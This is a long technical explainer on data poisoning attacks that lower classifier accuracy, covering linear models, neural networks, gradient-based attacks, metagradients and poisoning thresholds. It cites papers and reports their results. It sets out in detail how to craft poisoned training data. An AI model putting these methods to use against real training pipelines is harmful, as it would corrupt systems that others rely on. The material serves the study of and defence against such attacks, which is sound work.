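The clean data and the penalty are now constants, so the attacker only has to find poison that cancels their combined pull. For a linear model with a convex loss, any poison that does this makes w<sub>t</sub> the result of training. (Gradient canceling, an attack on neural networks, uses the same equation.)

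Koh and colleagues also show that the attacker usually needs only two distinct poisoned points, one for each label, and can use the rest of the budget for copies of them. The reason is easiest to see for the SVM. Each poisoned point with label +1 and a positive hinge loss under the final model contributes to the gradient in proportion to its input. The attacker can therefore replace all such points with the same number of copies of their average, which also has a positive loss, without changing the trained model. The same is true for label −1. Poisoned points with zero loss have no effect, so the attacker can drop them.

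Optimising only two images takes much less computation than optimising all the poisoned ones. On the 1s and 7s of MNIST, ε = 3% is about 390 images, so optimising all of them means choosing some 306,000 pixel values, compared with 1,568 for two images.

The argument requires the average of acceptable inputs to be acceptable too, which holds for pixel values but not for whole-number word counts. For logistic regression, Moreira Costa and colleagues note that the theorem allows fractional copies. It therefore doesn't prove that an attacker with a fixed whole number of points for each label can do just as well using only two locations.

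With ε = 3%, the attacks of Koh and colleagues raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews, even though the learner filtered out anomalous examples. The attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under the target parameters, so the learner can't reliably find it by looking for badly fitted examples.

In the KKT attack, the attacker must choose the number of poisoned points in advance, with no guarantee that this number is enough. The attack in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) avoids both drawbacks. It trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, finds the example whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model, adds that example to the poison, and repeats.

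In the number game, suppose the target is an estimate of 0. The estimate starts at 1, and the loss difference (1 − x)² − (0 − x)² equals 1 − 2x, which is largest at x = −5. Adding −5 lowers the estimate to 5/11. The best choice is then −5 again, and the second copy brings the estimate to exactly 0. One poisoned number is not enough to reach 0, so the poisoning threshold τ for this target is 2/10, or 20%. More extreme targets require more poison, and an estimate of −4 would take 50 copies of −5.

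To state their guarantee, Suya and colleagues measure the distance from the trained model to the target by the largest amount, over all possible examples, by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's. After T poisoned points, this distance is at most

[R(T) + L(D<sub>tr</sub>, w<sub>t</sub>) − L(D<sub>tr</sub>, w<sub>c</sub>)] / (γT)

Here w<sub>c</sub> are the weights from clean training, γ is a constant for the given target and task, and R(T) grows only as fast as log T under suitable conditions on the loss and the penalty. The difference between the two losses measures how much worse the target fits the clean data, and a larger difference may mean that more poison is needed to reach the target. When the logarithm dominates, going from 100 to 1,000 poisoned points lowers the bound by about 85%.

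In experiments by Suya and colleagues, the algorithm came closer to every target than the KKT attack did with the same number of points, but it was only about as good at lowering overall accuracy. The guarantee concerns how close training gets to a given target, and even reaching that target exactly does limited damage if the target is a mediocre one. Suya and colleagues took their targets from the heuristic of Koh and colleagues.

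### Is the bi-level problem worth solving?

None of these methods proves that it has found the most harmful poison. Moreira Costa and colleagues tried to find a provably optimal attack on logistic regression. They rewrote the bi-level problem so that its only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables, which suits solvers that split the range of possible answers into smaller and smaller pieces. Within an hour, solvers using the new form found much tighter upper limits on the damage, but certifying the best attack remained difficult even though the largest training set had only about 1,400 examples. A local search from five random starting points usually took less than a second and still damaged most of the models, but it couldn't rule out stronger poison.

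In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker can poison linear classifiers without solving the bi-level problem. They choose a class to attack and place poison, labelled as another class, where the chosen class's examples are most densely packed. A flat boundary can't bend around mislabelled images in the middle of a class, so the model tends to get either the poison or many real images wrong.

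The algorithm builds each poisoned image by mixing a few randomly chosen images of the attacked class, then adjusts the proportions to raise the estimated density. The attacker needs some data of the same kind, but doesn't need the training set or the model's weights, and never has to retrain the model.

Cinà and colleagues compared their heuristic with label flips and with gradient attacks that solve the bi-level problem approximately. They used pairs of MNIST digits with 400 training images and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 300, and averaged the test accuracy over five runs. The heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks, and by more when the penalty on large weights was weak. It also took much less computing time, and the reduction for logistic regression was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Its effect on accuracy is surprising because it puts the poison in quite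 a different place from the solution of the bi-level problem. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) also attributes the appeal of heuristics to the difficulty of solving the bi-level problem.

The comparison is inconclusive, though, because gradient attacks can stop at local maxima, so an attack that matches them may still be weaker than the best possible poison. Cinà and colleagues also did not include the min-max or KKT attacks, and their training sets were very small.

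Cinà and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights made models more robust, while Koh and colleagues found that it can make them more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. The difference may arise because Koh and colleagues' attacks had to get past filters, but neither paper tests this.

### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The damage from poisoning seems to depend more on the dataset than on the attack. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four attacks (influence, KKT, min-max and the model-targeted attack of 2020) against undefended linear models at ε = 3%. The four usually did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied more than tenfold between datasets.

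They explain the variation with three quantities computed from the clean model's weighted sums. The *separation* is the distance between the average sums of the two classes. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the sums within the classes. The *range* is the difference between the highest and lowest sums that the attacker could produce with acceptable inputs. A dataset should be hard to poison if its separation is large compared with both the spread and the range.

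The table gives their results for the linear SVM. Adult is a collection of census records, Dogfish is the set of dog and fish images, and Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase after poisoning (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
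| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On Enron, the attacker's range is about a hundred times the distance between the class averages, so a single poisoned email can have an extremely large effect on the model. On MNIST 1–7, the range is only about four times that distance. A model's accuracy before poisoning is a poor guide to its vulnerability. The SVM makes hardly any errors on Filtered Enron before poisoning, yet poisoning raises its error most on this dataset. On Adult, its error rate is already high, and poisoning barely increases it.

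In early experiments, Biggio and colleagues did much more damage to pairs of MNIST digits with one poisoned image in a hundred than the best of four later attacks did to the MNIST 1–7 pair with ε = 3%. Suya, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using heavily reduced versions of the dataset.

They also give theoretical reasons for the pattern. In their simplest case, each example is a single number, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the learner chooses only a threshold and which side of it to call positive. The most harmful poison again has only two distinct points, which are the ends of the allowed interval with the wrong labels.

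With a large enough budget and interval, this poison makes the learner swap the two sides. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the error rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. A smaller budget can only shift the threshold. Greater separation makes a swap more harmful but also harder to cause, because the swapped model fits the clean data so badly.

For linear models with any number of inputs, they prove that the error after the best possible attack is at most

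(clean model's average loss) + ε × (loss at the far end of the range)

Suppose the clean model has an average hinge loss of 0.1 and ε is 3%. If the range is 2, the loss at the far end is 3, and the error can't exceed 19%. If the range is 10, the limit rises to 43%. A low limit rules out any damaging attack, including unknown ones, but a high limit doesn't prove that one exists.

The experimental evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the seven datasets are pairs of MNIST digits, and two are versions of Enron. Suya, Zhang and colleagues calculated the table's three quantities only from test examples that the clean model classified correctly. When calculated from all test examples, the quantities for Adult matched its final error rate but not the increase in error. The authors accept that they have shown correlation, not causation. But when they gradually changed one factor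 on MNIST 1–7 and held the other fixed, the vulnerability also changed gradually.

The effect of Moreira Costa and colleagues' local attacks on logistic regression varied similarly between datasets. At ε = 5%, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points for breast-cancer records, 13.2 for banknotes and 26.0 for the emails in Spambase. It fell by only 1.2 points for a model of stock-market movements, but that model's accuracy was 51.2% before the attack, barely better than chance.

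Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest several explanations, including how far clean examples lie from the boundary and how much the allowed inputs differ from real ones. These resemble the factors in the table, but the researchers did not measure them. The difference between allowed and real inputs may be particularly important for spam filters that count words. Most emails contain few of the words on the list, so an attacker who can set every word to its highest recorded frequency at once can create messages unlike any the filter would normally see.

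## How do gradient-based attacks reach a neural network?

The zero-slope equation that replaces training for a linear model is much less useful for a neural network. Many sets of weights besides the trained ones satisfy it, and it may not determine how the trained weights respond to a change in the poison. Attacks on neural networks therefore either approximate that response or calculate it from the training steps.

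### Why the calculation for linear models breaks down

The problem appears in the game with ten numbers when the learner's estimate is the product of two weights, a × b. The clean numbers again have a mean of 1, and the attacker adds x. The product is about the smallest model with the layered structure of a neural network, because one weight multiplies the output of the other.

The best estimate is still the average of the eleven numbers, (10 + x)/11. At x = 1 the average is 1, and the learner can reach it with any a and b whose product is 1, such as a = b = 1 or a = 2 and b = 0.5. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is constant, so the matrix of second derivatives, H, has no inverse and the formula −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x is undefined.

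The zero-slope equation also has a false solution at a = b = 0. Changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the loss has no slope there, even though the estimate is wrong. At this solution the estimate is 0 for every x, so an attacker who used it would conclude that the poison has no effect.

In a real network, H is often invertible, but the loss is nearly flat in many directions. If the curvature in one direction is 0.0001, the inverse multiplies any error in that direction by 10,000. A squared penalty on the weights removes the flat directions of a convex loss, but it may not be enough for a network, because a non-convex loss can also curve downwards. Training also usually stops before the slope is exactly zero.

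Influence functions use the same inverse. They were fairly accurate for the average of ten numbers, but Lu and colleagues cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) as evidence that they are inaccurate for neural networks. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write that implicit differentiation in general works well for strongly convex losses but is not guaranteed to be correct on large non-convex models.

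The weights a network reaches depend on where training starts, so the attacker also has to choose the simulated learner's starting weights each time the poison changes. With a warm start, the learner continues from its latest weights, and with a cold start, it returns to the same initial weights. Lu and colleagues take this distinction from Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022). A warm start takes less computation because a small change in the poison requires little retraining. But the simulated learner's weights may still reflect earlier versions of the poison, while the real learner will train only on the final version.

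The last obstacle is the size of H. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so H would have some 120 trillion entries and take up nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each.

### Back-gradient: differentiating a few training steps

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues introduced the back-gradient attack in 2017. It needs no inverse because it treats training as a series of known calculations and differentiates those. One step of gradient descent with step size η is

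w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − η ∂L/∂w

The poisoned input x affects every such step through the slope. Differentiating with respect to x gives

dw<sub>t+1</sub>/dx = (I − ηH) dw<sub>t</sub>/dx − η ∂²L/∂w∂x

Here H is calculated at the current weights, and I is again the identity matrix. The first term on the right carries forward the effect of x on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current step. The initial weights don't depend on x, so the calculation starts from zero. After a chosen number of steps, the attacker multiplies the result by the slope of the validation loss. Working backwards from the validation loss takes less computation, because the computer then carries only one vector from step to step.

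The accuracy of the result depends on the number of steps. Suppose the learner in the original ten-number game closes a tenth of the distance to the average with each step. After full training, raising x by one unit moves the estimate by 1/11. After two steps, the estimate has moved by only 19% of that amount, and after 20 steps by 88%.

With a single weight, a calculation over only a few training steps gives the right direction for the poison's effect but underestimates its size. A network has many weights, and some combinations of them change much faster than others. Where the loss is flatter and each step closes only 1% of the distance, two steps capture 2% of the full effect and 20 steps capture 18%. A short calculation therefore gives too much importance to whatever training changes first, and may favour poison whose effect doesn't last.

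Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST subsets with 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues ran the published code on the full dataset at ε = 3%, where the small convolutional network lost only 0.09 percentage points of accuracy, or nine test images. The attack took 2,153 hours, about 90 days.

The method takes so long because it optimises the poisoned images one at a time. Each of the 1,260 images took about 1.7 hours. At that rate, an attack with ε = 100% would take eight years. Lu and colleagues thought the method needed too much computation to try on CIFAR-10.

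### MetaPoison: short runs on many models

MetaPoison (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) also differentiates through a few training steps, but does so for many models and averages the results. It was designed for targeted attacks. Lu and colleagues adapted it to lower overall accuracy and kept the original settings of two training steps, 24 models and 60 updates of the poison.

Averaging over several models makes the poison less dependent on one set of weights. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the first model's validation loss by 3 and lowers the second model's by 3, while brightening another pixel raises both losses by 1. An attacker with only the first model would choose the first pixel. Averaged over both models, that pixel doesn't change the loss, so the attacker would choose the second pixel, which is more likely to work on a model the attacker hasn't seen.

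But averaging doesn't correct for the short runs. All 24 models give a gradient based on two steps, so the average still gives little information about the effects of longer training.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues found a practical way to calculate the total gradient used for linear models, −(∂L<sub>v</sub>/∂w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂x, for a neural network. Their attack is called total gradient descent ascent because the attacker ascends the validation loss along the total gradient while the simulated learner descends the training loss.

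The saving comes from the order of multiplication. The attacker first combines the inverse with the slope of the validation loss, which gives a single vector v with one entry per weight. Finding it means solving

H v = ∂L<sub>v</sub>/∂w

To solve this equation, the conjugate gradient method starts with a guess for v, multiplies it by H, and compares the result with the right-hand side. It then repeatedly corrects the guess, each time along a new direction chosen so that the correction doesn't undo earlier ones.

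The method uses H only to multiply vectors, which a computer can do without constructing H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move in the direction of v. Ordinary deep-learning software can calculate it in the time it takes to compute a few gradients. Each round of conjugate gradients therefore takes time proportional to the number of weights, rather than to its square.

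Lu and colleagues note that calculating through more and more training steps leads to the same total gradient, so their method could capture the slow effects that MetaPoison misses. The method makes the calculation practical, but it isn't guaranteed to give the right answer for a network. Conjugate gradients are designed for a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and a network's loss may not. The formula also describes a fully trained learner, while the simulated learner takes only a limited number of steps between changes in the poison.

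*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests another approximation, KFAC, on the same poisoning problem, using code adapted from Lu and colleagues. KFAC treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with two much smaller matrices, which are easier to invert.

### One network to make all the poison

Even with an efficient gradient, optimising the images one by one would be slow. Lu and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the generator, to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones. The attack proceeds as follows:

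1. The attacker trains a copy of the learner's model on clean data, and trains the generator to reproduce the images it receives.
2. The generator receives ordinary images with their labels and returns altered images, which keep the same labels.
3. The attacker uses the total gradient to adjust the generator's weights so that the validation loss rises.
4. The simulated learner takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned images together.
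5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 over 200 passes through the data, then produces the final poison.

The generator for MNIST is a three-layer network, and the one for CIFAR-10 is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier framework by Yang and colleagues that also uses an autoencoder to produce poisoned examples.

A generator has a fixed number of weights, however many images it makes. Optimising pixels directly would mean choosing about 988,000 values for MNIST at ε = 3%, and 33 million at ε = 100%. Lu and colleagues report that their attack's running time doesn't increase with ε. Against the convolutional network on MNIST, their attack did more damage than back-gradient and took 75 hours rather than 2,153. Some of the difference may be due to the implementation, because they ran the published back-gradient code instead of rebuilding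 it in their own framework.

When Lu and colleagues skipped the first stage of the generator's training, the poisoned images looked obviously different from real digits, and the attack kept only 9% to 38% of its effect on accuracy, depending on the model.

The generator may also limit the attack, because it can't make every possible image. Lu and colleagues found that their poison for logistic regression was visibly distorted, while their poison for neural networks looked almost the same as clean data. They suggest that the generator wasn't flexible enough to produce very strong poison for networks. If so, the small drops in accuracy are partly due to the attack's design.

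### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares the two attacks that Lu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3%. The hours are for producing the poison and don't include training the final model.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | After MetaPoison (%) | Hours | After total gradient descent ascent (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44 | 68.14 | 35 | 65.15 | 42 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 92.90 | 108 | 89.41 | 162 |

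Total gradient descent ascent lowered accuracy by 4.29 points for the small network and 5.54 for ResNet-18. Both drops are larger than ε. ResNet-18's mistakes on the 10,000 test images more than doubled, from 505 to 1,059.

MetaPoison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points. For the small network, the paper reports a drop of 1.13 points, but the accuracies it lists imply 1.30, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. Either way, total gradient descent ascent lowered accuracy by more than twice as much. Averaged short runs might do better with other settings, because Lu and colleagues used ones designed for targeted attacks.

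The running times are also hard to compare. For total gradient descent ascent, Lu and colleagues split the dataset into eight parts and attacked each on a separate graphics processor. If 162 hours is the elapsed time with all eight running at once, the attack on ResNet-18 used almost 1,300 processor-hours. Each run also computed its poison using only about 4,400 clean images, while the final model trained on all 35,000. Lu and colleagues say that splitting the dataset worked well in practice, but they don't show how much stronger an attack on the whole dataset would have been.

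### The effect of step counts and starting points

Lu and colleagues used MNIST to test how the attacker and the simulated learner should take turns. The table gives the drop in the three-layer network's accuracy for each combination.

| Attacker's steps per round | Learner's steps per round | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.19 |

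The order was the same for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues attribute the third combination's success to the attacker's extra updates, which solve the outer problem better. But this doesn't explain why 20 steps each for the attacker and learner did worse, since the attacker took just as many. The third combination also needed ten times as much computation as the second, because an attacker step takes more computation than a learner step. They therefore used one attacker step and 20 learner steps in their main experiments.

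Another result suggests that the attack often fails to find the most damaging poison. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points, but poison designed for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points. The search evidently missed more damaging poison even for a model with a convex loss.

Using a cold start instead of the usual warm start reduced the accuracy drop from 1.50 to 1.27 points for the three-layer network and from 1.11 to 0.80 for the convolutional network. But the cold start reset the simulated learner to weights already learned from clean data, whereas the real learner would start from random weights and complete its training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether repeating the real training procedure would help the attacker.

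### Metagradients: differentiating the whole of training

Engstrom and colleagues did repeat the complete training procedure, and they got much stronger results. Their metagradient is the derivative of the final model's loss with respect to any choice made before training, such as the contents of the dataset. When that choice is the poison, the metagradient is the same as the total gradient. They calculate it exactly by differentiating every training step, from the last to the first.

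The first problem is memory. Working backwards through training requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which would take terabytes even for a model trained on MNIST. Storing only the weights after each step and recalculating the rest still takes too much memory for large models.

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few sets of weights and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For a run of 2,500 steps divided into 50 segments of 50, it first trains the model and saves the weights at the start of each segment. It then reruns the last segment, saves the weights at each of its 50 steps, works backwards through them, and deletes them. It repeats this for each earlier segment in turn, from last to first. It stores at most about 100 sets of weights at a time, and by their formula it takes about three times as many training steps as a single run. The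 reruns must match the original exactly, so the order of the examples and all other random choices have to stay fixed.

The second problem is that an exact gradient can be useless. For standard training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got gradients that were infinite or unhelpful. The final loss can change so erratically with the poison that its slope at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss at nearby points.

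Metasmoothness measures how consistently a network's weights respond to changes in the training images. Computing it requires three training runs. The first uses the original images, the second adds a small random change to some of them, and the third adds twice that change. A weight responds consistently if it increases between the first and second runs and again between the second and third. If it increases and then decreases, a gradient won't predict its response well. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and gives more importance to weights that move further.

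Engstrom and colleagues then adjusted the learner's network to raise this score. They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area of the image, with averaging. They also reduced the scale of the network's final outputs and moved batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, ahead of the non-linear functions. Such changes lowered accuracy only slightly and made metagradients much more useful.

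The target was a ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 10,000 used for validation. The attacker replaced 1,000 training images, a poisoned share λ of 2.5%. The attack starts with the original images. In each round, it trains a new model from random weights on newly shuffled data and computes the metagradient. It then moves each value in the poison by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the validation loss, and returns any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest limit.

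Accuracy on the test images fell from 92.4% to 78%, a drop almost six times λ. A single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%. Gradient canceling, which works backwards from a harmful model chosen in advance, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same conditions. It had lowered accuracy more in earlier tests, which allowed pixel values outside the range of a real image.

The attacker can't normally choose the learner's network, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poison to a standard model's training set. The model's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This 10.2-point drop is the more realistic result, and it's still about four times λ.

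These figures are strong evidence that weak attacks account for part of the apparent robustness of neural networks. They don't show how large that part is, because Engstrom and colleagues also gave their attacker more freedom than Lu and colleagues did. Their attacker removed clean images as well as adding poisoned ones. It could also change the labels, even to mixtures such as 60% cat and 40% dog, which an ordinary dataset wouldn't contain.

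Engstrom and colleagues say that they improved on earlier attacks by an order of magnitude, but the comparison is with gradient canceling restricted to valid pixels. They didn't compare their attack directly with total gradient descent ascent, which had already lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. The networks, budgets and rules for the poison all differ, so we can't tell from the published drops in accuracy how much of the improvement comes from the better gradient.

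The attack also takes a lot of computation. Differentiating a training step takes two to three times as many operations as the ordinary backward pass within it, and the software for it is less optimised. The attacker repeats this in every round, and the rounds have to run one after another because each depends on the poison from the one before.

### New poison at every training step

Another approach is to choose poisoned data according to the gradient it produces. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) uses gradient matching for targeted attacks. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) applies a related idea to lowering accuracy, with a much more powerful attacker.

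Gradient-based attacks began with attacks on distributed training, where several computers each calculate a gradient and send it to a central learner. A dishonest participant can ruin the model by sending any list of numbers in place of its gradient. A data poisoner has less control, because the learner calculates the gradient from the examples the poisoner sends. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, usually far fewer than the network has weights, so most harmful gradients don't correspond exactly to any image.

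Bouaziz and colleagues therefore look for images that come close. Their attacker first estimates the clean gradient from other data of the same kind. For each weight, it subtracts a multiple of the spread between examples from the average gradient. The resulting gradient pushes every weight in a harmful direction. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient is as close as possible to this one. Other researchers had already used this last step, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private training data.

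When the attack poisoned 1% of each batch, training diverged in three out of four runs for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the attack as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to random guessing with a minority of poisoned points.

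But this is a different game from the one Lu and colleagues studied. The attacker sees the learner's current weights and makes new poison at every training step, so it responds to the learner instead of committing to a dataset in advance. The 1% is also not comparable with ε = 3%. If the attacker makes new images for every batch, over 50 passes through the data it supplies about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. An attacker who can only put files on a website can't see the learner's weights or supply new images for every batch.

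The result also depended on the training method. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, which makes sudden divergence less likely. With Adam, the attack never caused a collapse. When 20% of each batch was poisoned, the network's best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, though the network needed 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of four.

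Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches and are usually trained with methods like Adam. The attack was far less successful against them and needed more poison. The collapse at 1% may therefore have more to do with the instability of plain gradient descent than with neural networks in general.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) uses gradient inversion to exploit a weakness of ReLU, a common non-linear function that turns every negative input into zero. If a neuron's input is negative for all the training examples, its output is always zero and its weights receive no gradient. The neuron is then "dead", and further training may never revive it.

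One attack in the paper only selects a short series of examples for the model to see first, without changing the images or labels. This lowered accuracy on MNIST, but the model continued to learn. In a separate experiment, the attacker added gradient-inverted examples without controlling the order, and accuracy was still substantially lower after five passes through the data. Five passes is short compared with the 100 that Lu and colleagues used to train their MNIST models, so a model trained for longer might recover.

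## Can an attacker pick the harmful model first and work backwards?

Most attacks on neural networks start with the poison and work out what model training on it will produce. The KKT attack on linear models instead starts from a harmful set of weights, called the target parameters, and works backwards to the poison. The same approach works on neural networks, where it spares the attacker from differentiating through training. It also lets the attacker estimate how much poison a given target would require before making any.

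### The damage from editing weights directly

An attacker who could edit a trained network's weights would not need to poison its training data. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied such edits, which they called parameter corruption. They asked how much the loss can rise if no weight changes by more than a small, fixed amount. Their method computes the gradient of the loss and moves each weight by that amount in the direction that raises the loss.

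They tried this on ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. When each weight could change by at most 0.001, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.3% to 36.1%, while random changes of the same size made no noticeable difference. A network has millions of weights, and almost every direction of change is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a random change hardly affects the loss. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, changing 100 well-chosen weights by 1 each reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 0.1%.

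In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) compared parameter corruption with total gradient descent ascent, their own poisoning attack from the year before. They measured how far each attack moved the weights relative to the clean model. On MNIST, poisoning with ε = 3% moved the three-layer network's weights by 0.55 and lowered accuracy by 1.50 percentage points. Parameter corruption moved them less, by 0.5, but lowered accuracy by 20.03 points.

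Distance is a poor predictor of harm, though. A network has many good sets of weights, and training on slightly different data can move it from one to another without lowering its accuracy. In the paper's appendix, random changes at a distance of 0.1 lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 15.37 points, while gradient-based changes lowered it by only 0.99. This result is unexplained and is the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found. It shows that the gradient-based changes were not always the most harmful ones.

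Even so, the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Either the attacks generated weak poisoned data, or no mixture of clean and poisoned data would make training produce such harmful weights.

### When clean and poisoned data balance

Let w be the target parameters. Let g(μ) be the gradient of the loss at w, averaged over the clean training examples, and let g(ν) be the same average over the poisoned points. (The Greek letters stand for the two sets of data.) Lu and colleagues call w reachable if the attacker can find poisoned points for which

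g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0

This is the zero-slope equation again, without the penalty on large weights. At the weights from clean training, g(μ) is zero, so the attacker has nothing to do. It is not zero at a harmful target, because the clean data would pull training towards a better model. The poison has to pull equally hard in the opposite direction, and ε enters the equation because a small number of poisoned points has to balance a much larger number of clean ones.

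Letting the attacker add more examples never makes a target model harder to reach, since the extra ones can be copies of clean examples. But some targets can't be reached however many examples the attacker adds, because no training set has zero gradient at their parameters.

Even if w is reachable, training a neural network may not end there, because the loss can have zero slope in many places. Training that starts from random weights may never come near w.

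### The threshold for logistic regression

For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues turn the reachability condition into a formula. Give each example a label y of +1 or −1, and let t be the target model's weighted sum for that example multiplied by y. A positive t means that the target model agrees with the label, and a larger t means that it does so more confidently. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

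−y x / (1 + e<sup>t</sup>)

Now take the inner product of this gradient with w, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Written with angle brackets, it is

⟨w, gradient⟩ = −t / (1 + e<sup>t</sup>)

The result is the rate at which the example's loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. A negative result means the example pulls the weights away from zero, and a positive result means it pulls them towards zero.

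| t | Inner product with w |
|---|---|
| −3 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.269 |
| 1.28 | −0.278 |
| 3 | −0.142 |
| 10 | −0.0005 |

The inward pull has no limit, but the outward pull never exceeds 0.278. The outward pull is weak when t is close to zero, because changing the size of the weights barely affects the example's loss. It is also weak when t is large, because the target model already fits the example so well that the example's gradient almost vanishes. It is strongest at t ≈ 1.28, where the target model gives the example's label a probability of about 78%.

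The exact limit is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function and W(1/e) is the number z for which z·e<sup>z</sup> equals 1/e. Setting the derivative of t / (1 + e<sup>t</sup>) to zero gives (t − 1)e<sup>t−1</sup> = 1/e, so the best t is 1 + W(1/e). Substituting this back gives a maximum pull of W(1/e).

The threshold follows in one step. Taking the inner product of the reachability equation with w gives

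⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ = 0

The second inner product is an average over the poisoned points, so it can't be lower than −W(1/e). The poison can balance the clean data only if ε is at least

τ = max{⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0}

This is the poisoning threshold τ for w, roughly 3.6 times ⟨w, g(μ)⟩. It is high when the target model is confidently wrong about many clean examples, because those examples pull hard towards smaller weights. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, the clean data pull towards larger weights and the poison has to pull towards smaller ones. The poison's pull in that direction has no limit, so any amount of poison is enough and τ is zero. Calculating τ takes one pass through the clean data and no training.

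So far this shows only that an attack with less poison than τ must fail. Lu and colleagues also prove that τ is enough if the attacker can use any input values. The attacker puts all the poison at a single input that is a multiple of g(μ). The poison's gradient then points along the same line as g(μ), so if the two cancel in the direction of w, they cancel in every direction. If the attacker can't use such an input, for instance because pixel values have limits, reaching the target may take more poison than τ.

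Other common losses for two-class linear models behave similarly. For the SVM's hinge loss, the outward pull is at most 1, so the threshold is ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ itself.

### An example with three points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the formula with three training points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 have positive labels, and the point at 0 has a negative label. The model has one weight for the position and a constant term. Training on this clean data gives w\* = (0, ln 2), which ignores the position and gives every point a 2/3 probability of being positive, matching the fraction of positive points in the data.

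Suppose the target is 2w\* = (0, 2 ln 2). This model also predicts "positive" everywhere, but with a probability of 4/5. At these weights, each positive point contributes −0.2 to the gradient for the constant term, and the negative point contributes 0.8. The average over the three points is 0.133. Multiplying by 2 ln 2 (1.386) gives ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ ≈ 0.185, and dividing by W(1/e) gives τ ≈ 0.66. The paper gives 0.67 because it rounds earlier.

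We can check this by counting. To make the learner estimate that four in five points are positive, the attacker can add two positive points at 0, which makes four positives and one negative. The ratio of poisoned to clean points is then 2/3, or about 0.667, which is just above the threshold.

The target 2w\* does no damage because it makes the same predictions as w\*. The attacker would add poisoned data two-thirds the size of the clean dataset and only make the model more confident. The threshold for w\* itself is zero.

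An attacker can shrink a harmful model in the same way. A linear classifier's prediction depends only on whether the weighted sum is positive or negative, so halving all the weights changes no predictions. But the training loss also depends on the size of the sum. A model with smaller weights is less confident in its mistakes, so the gradient from the clean examples is smaller. As the weights approach zero, so does ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, and τ falls with it.

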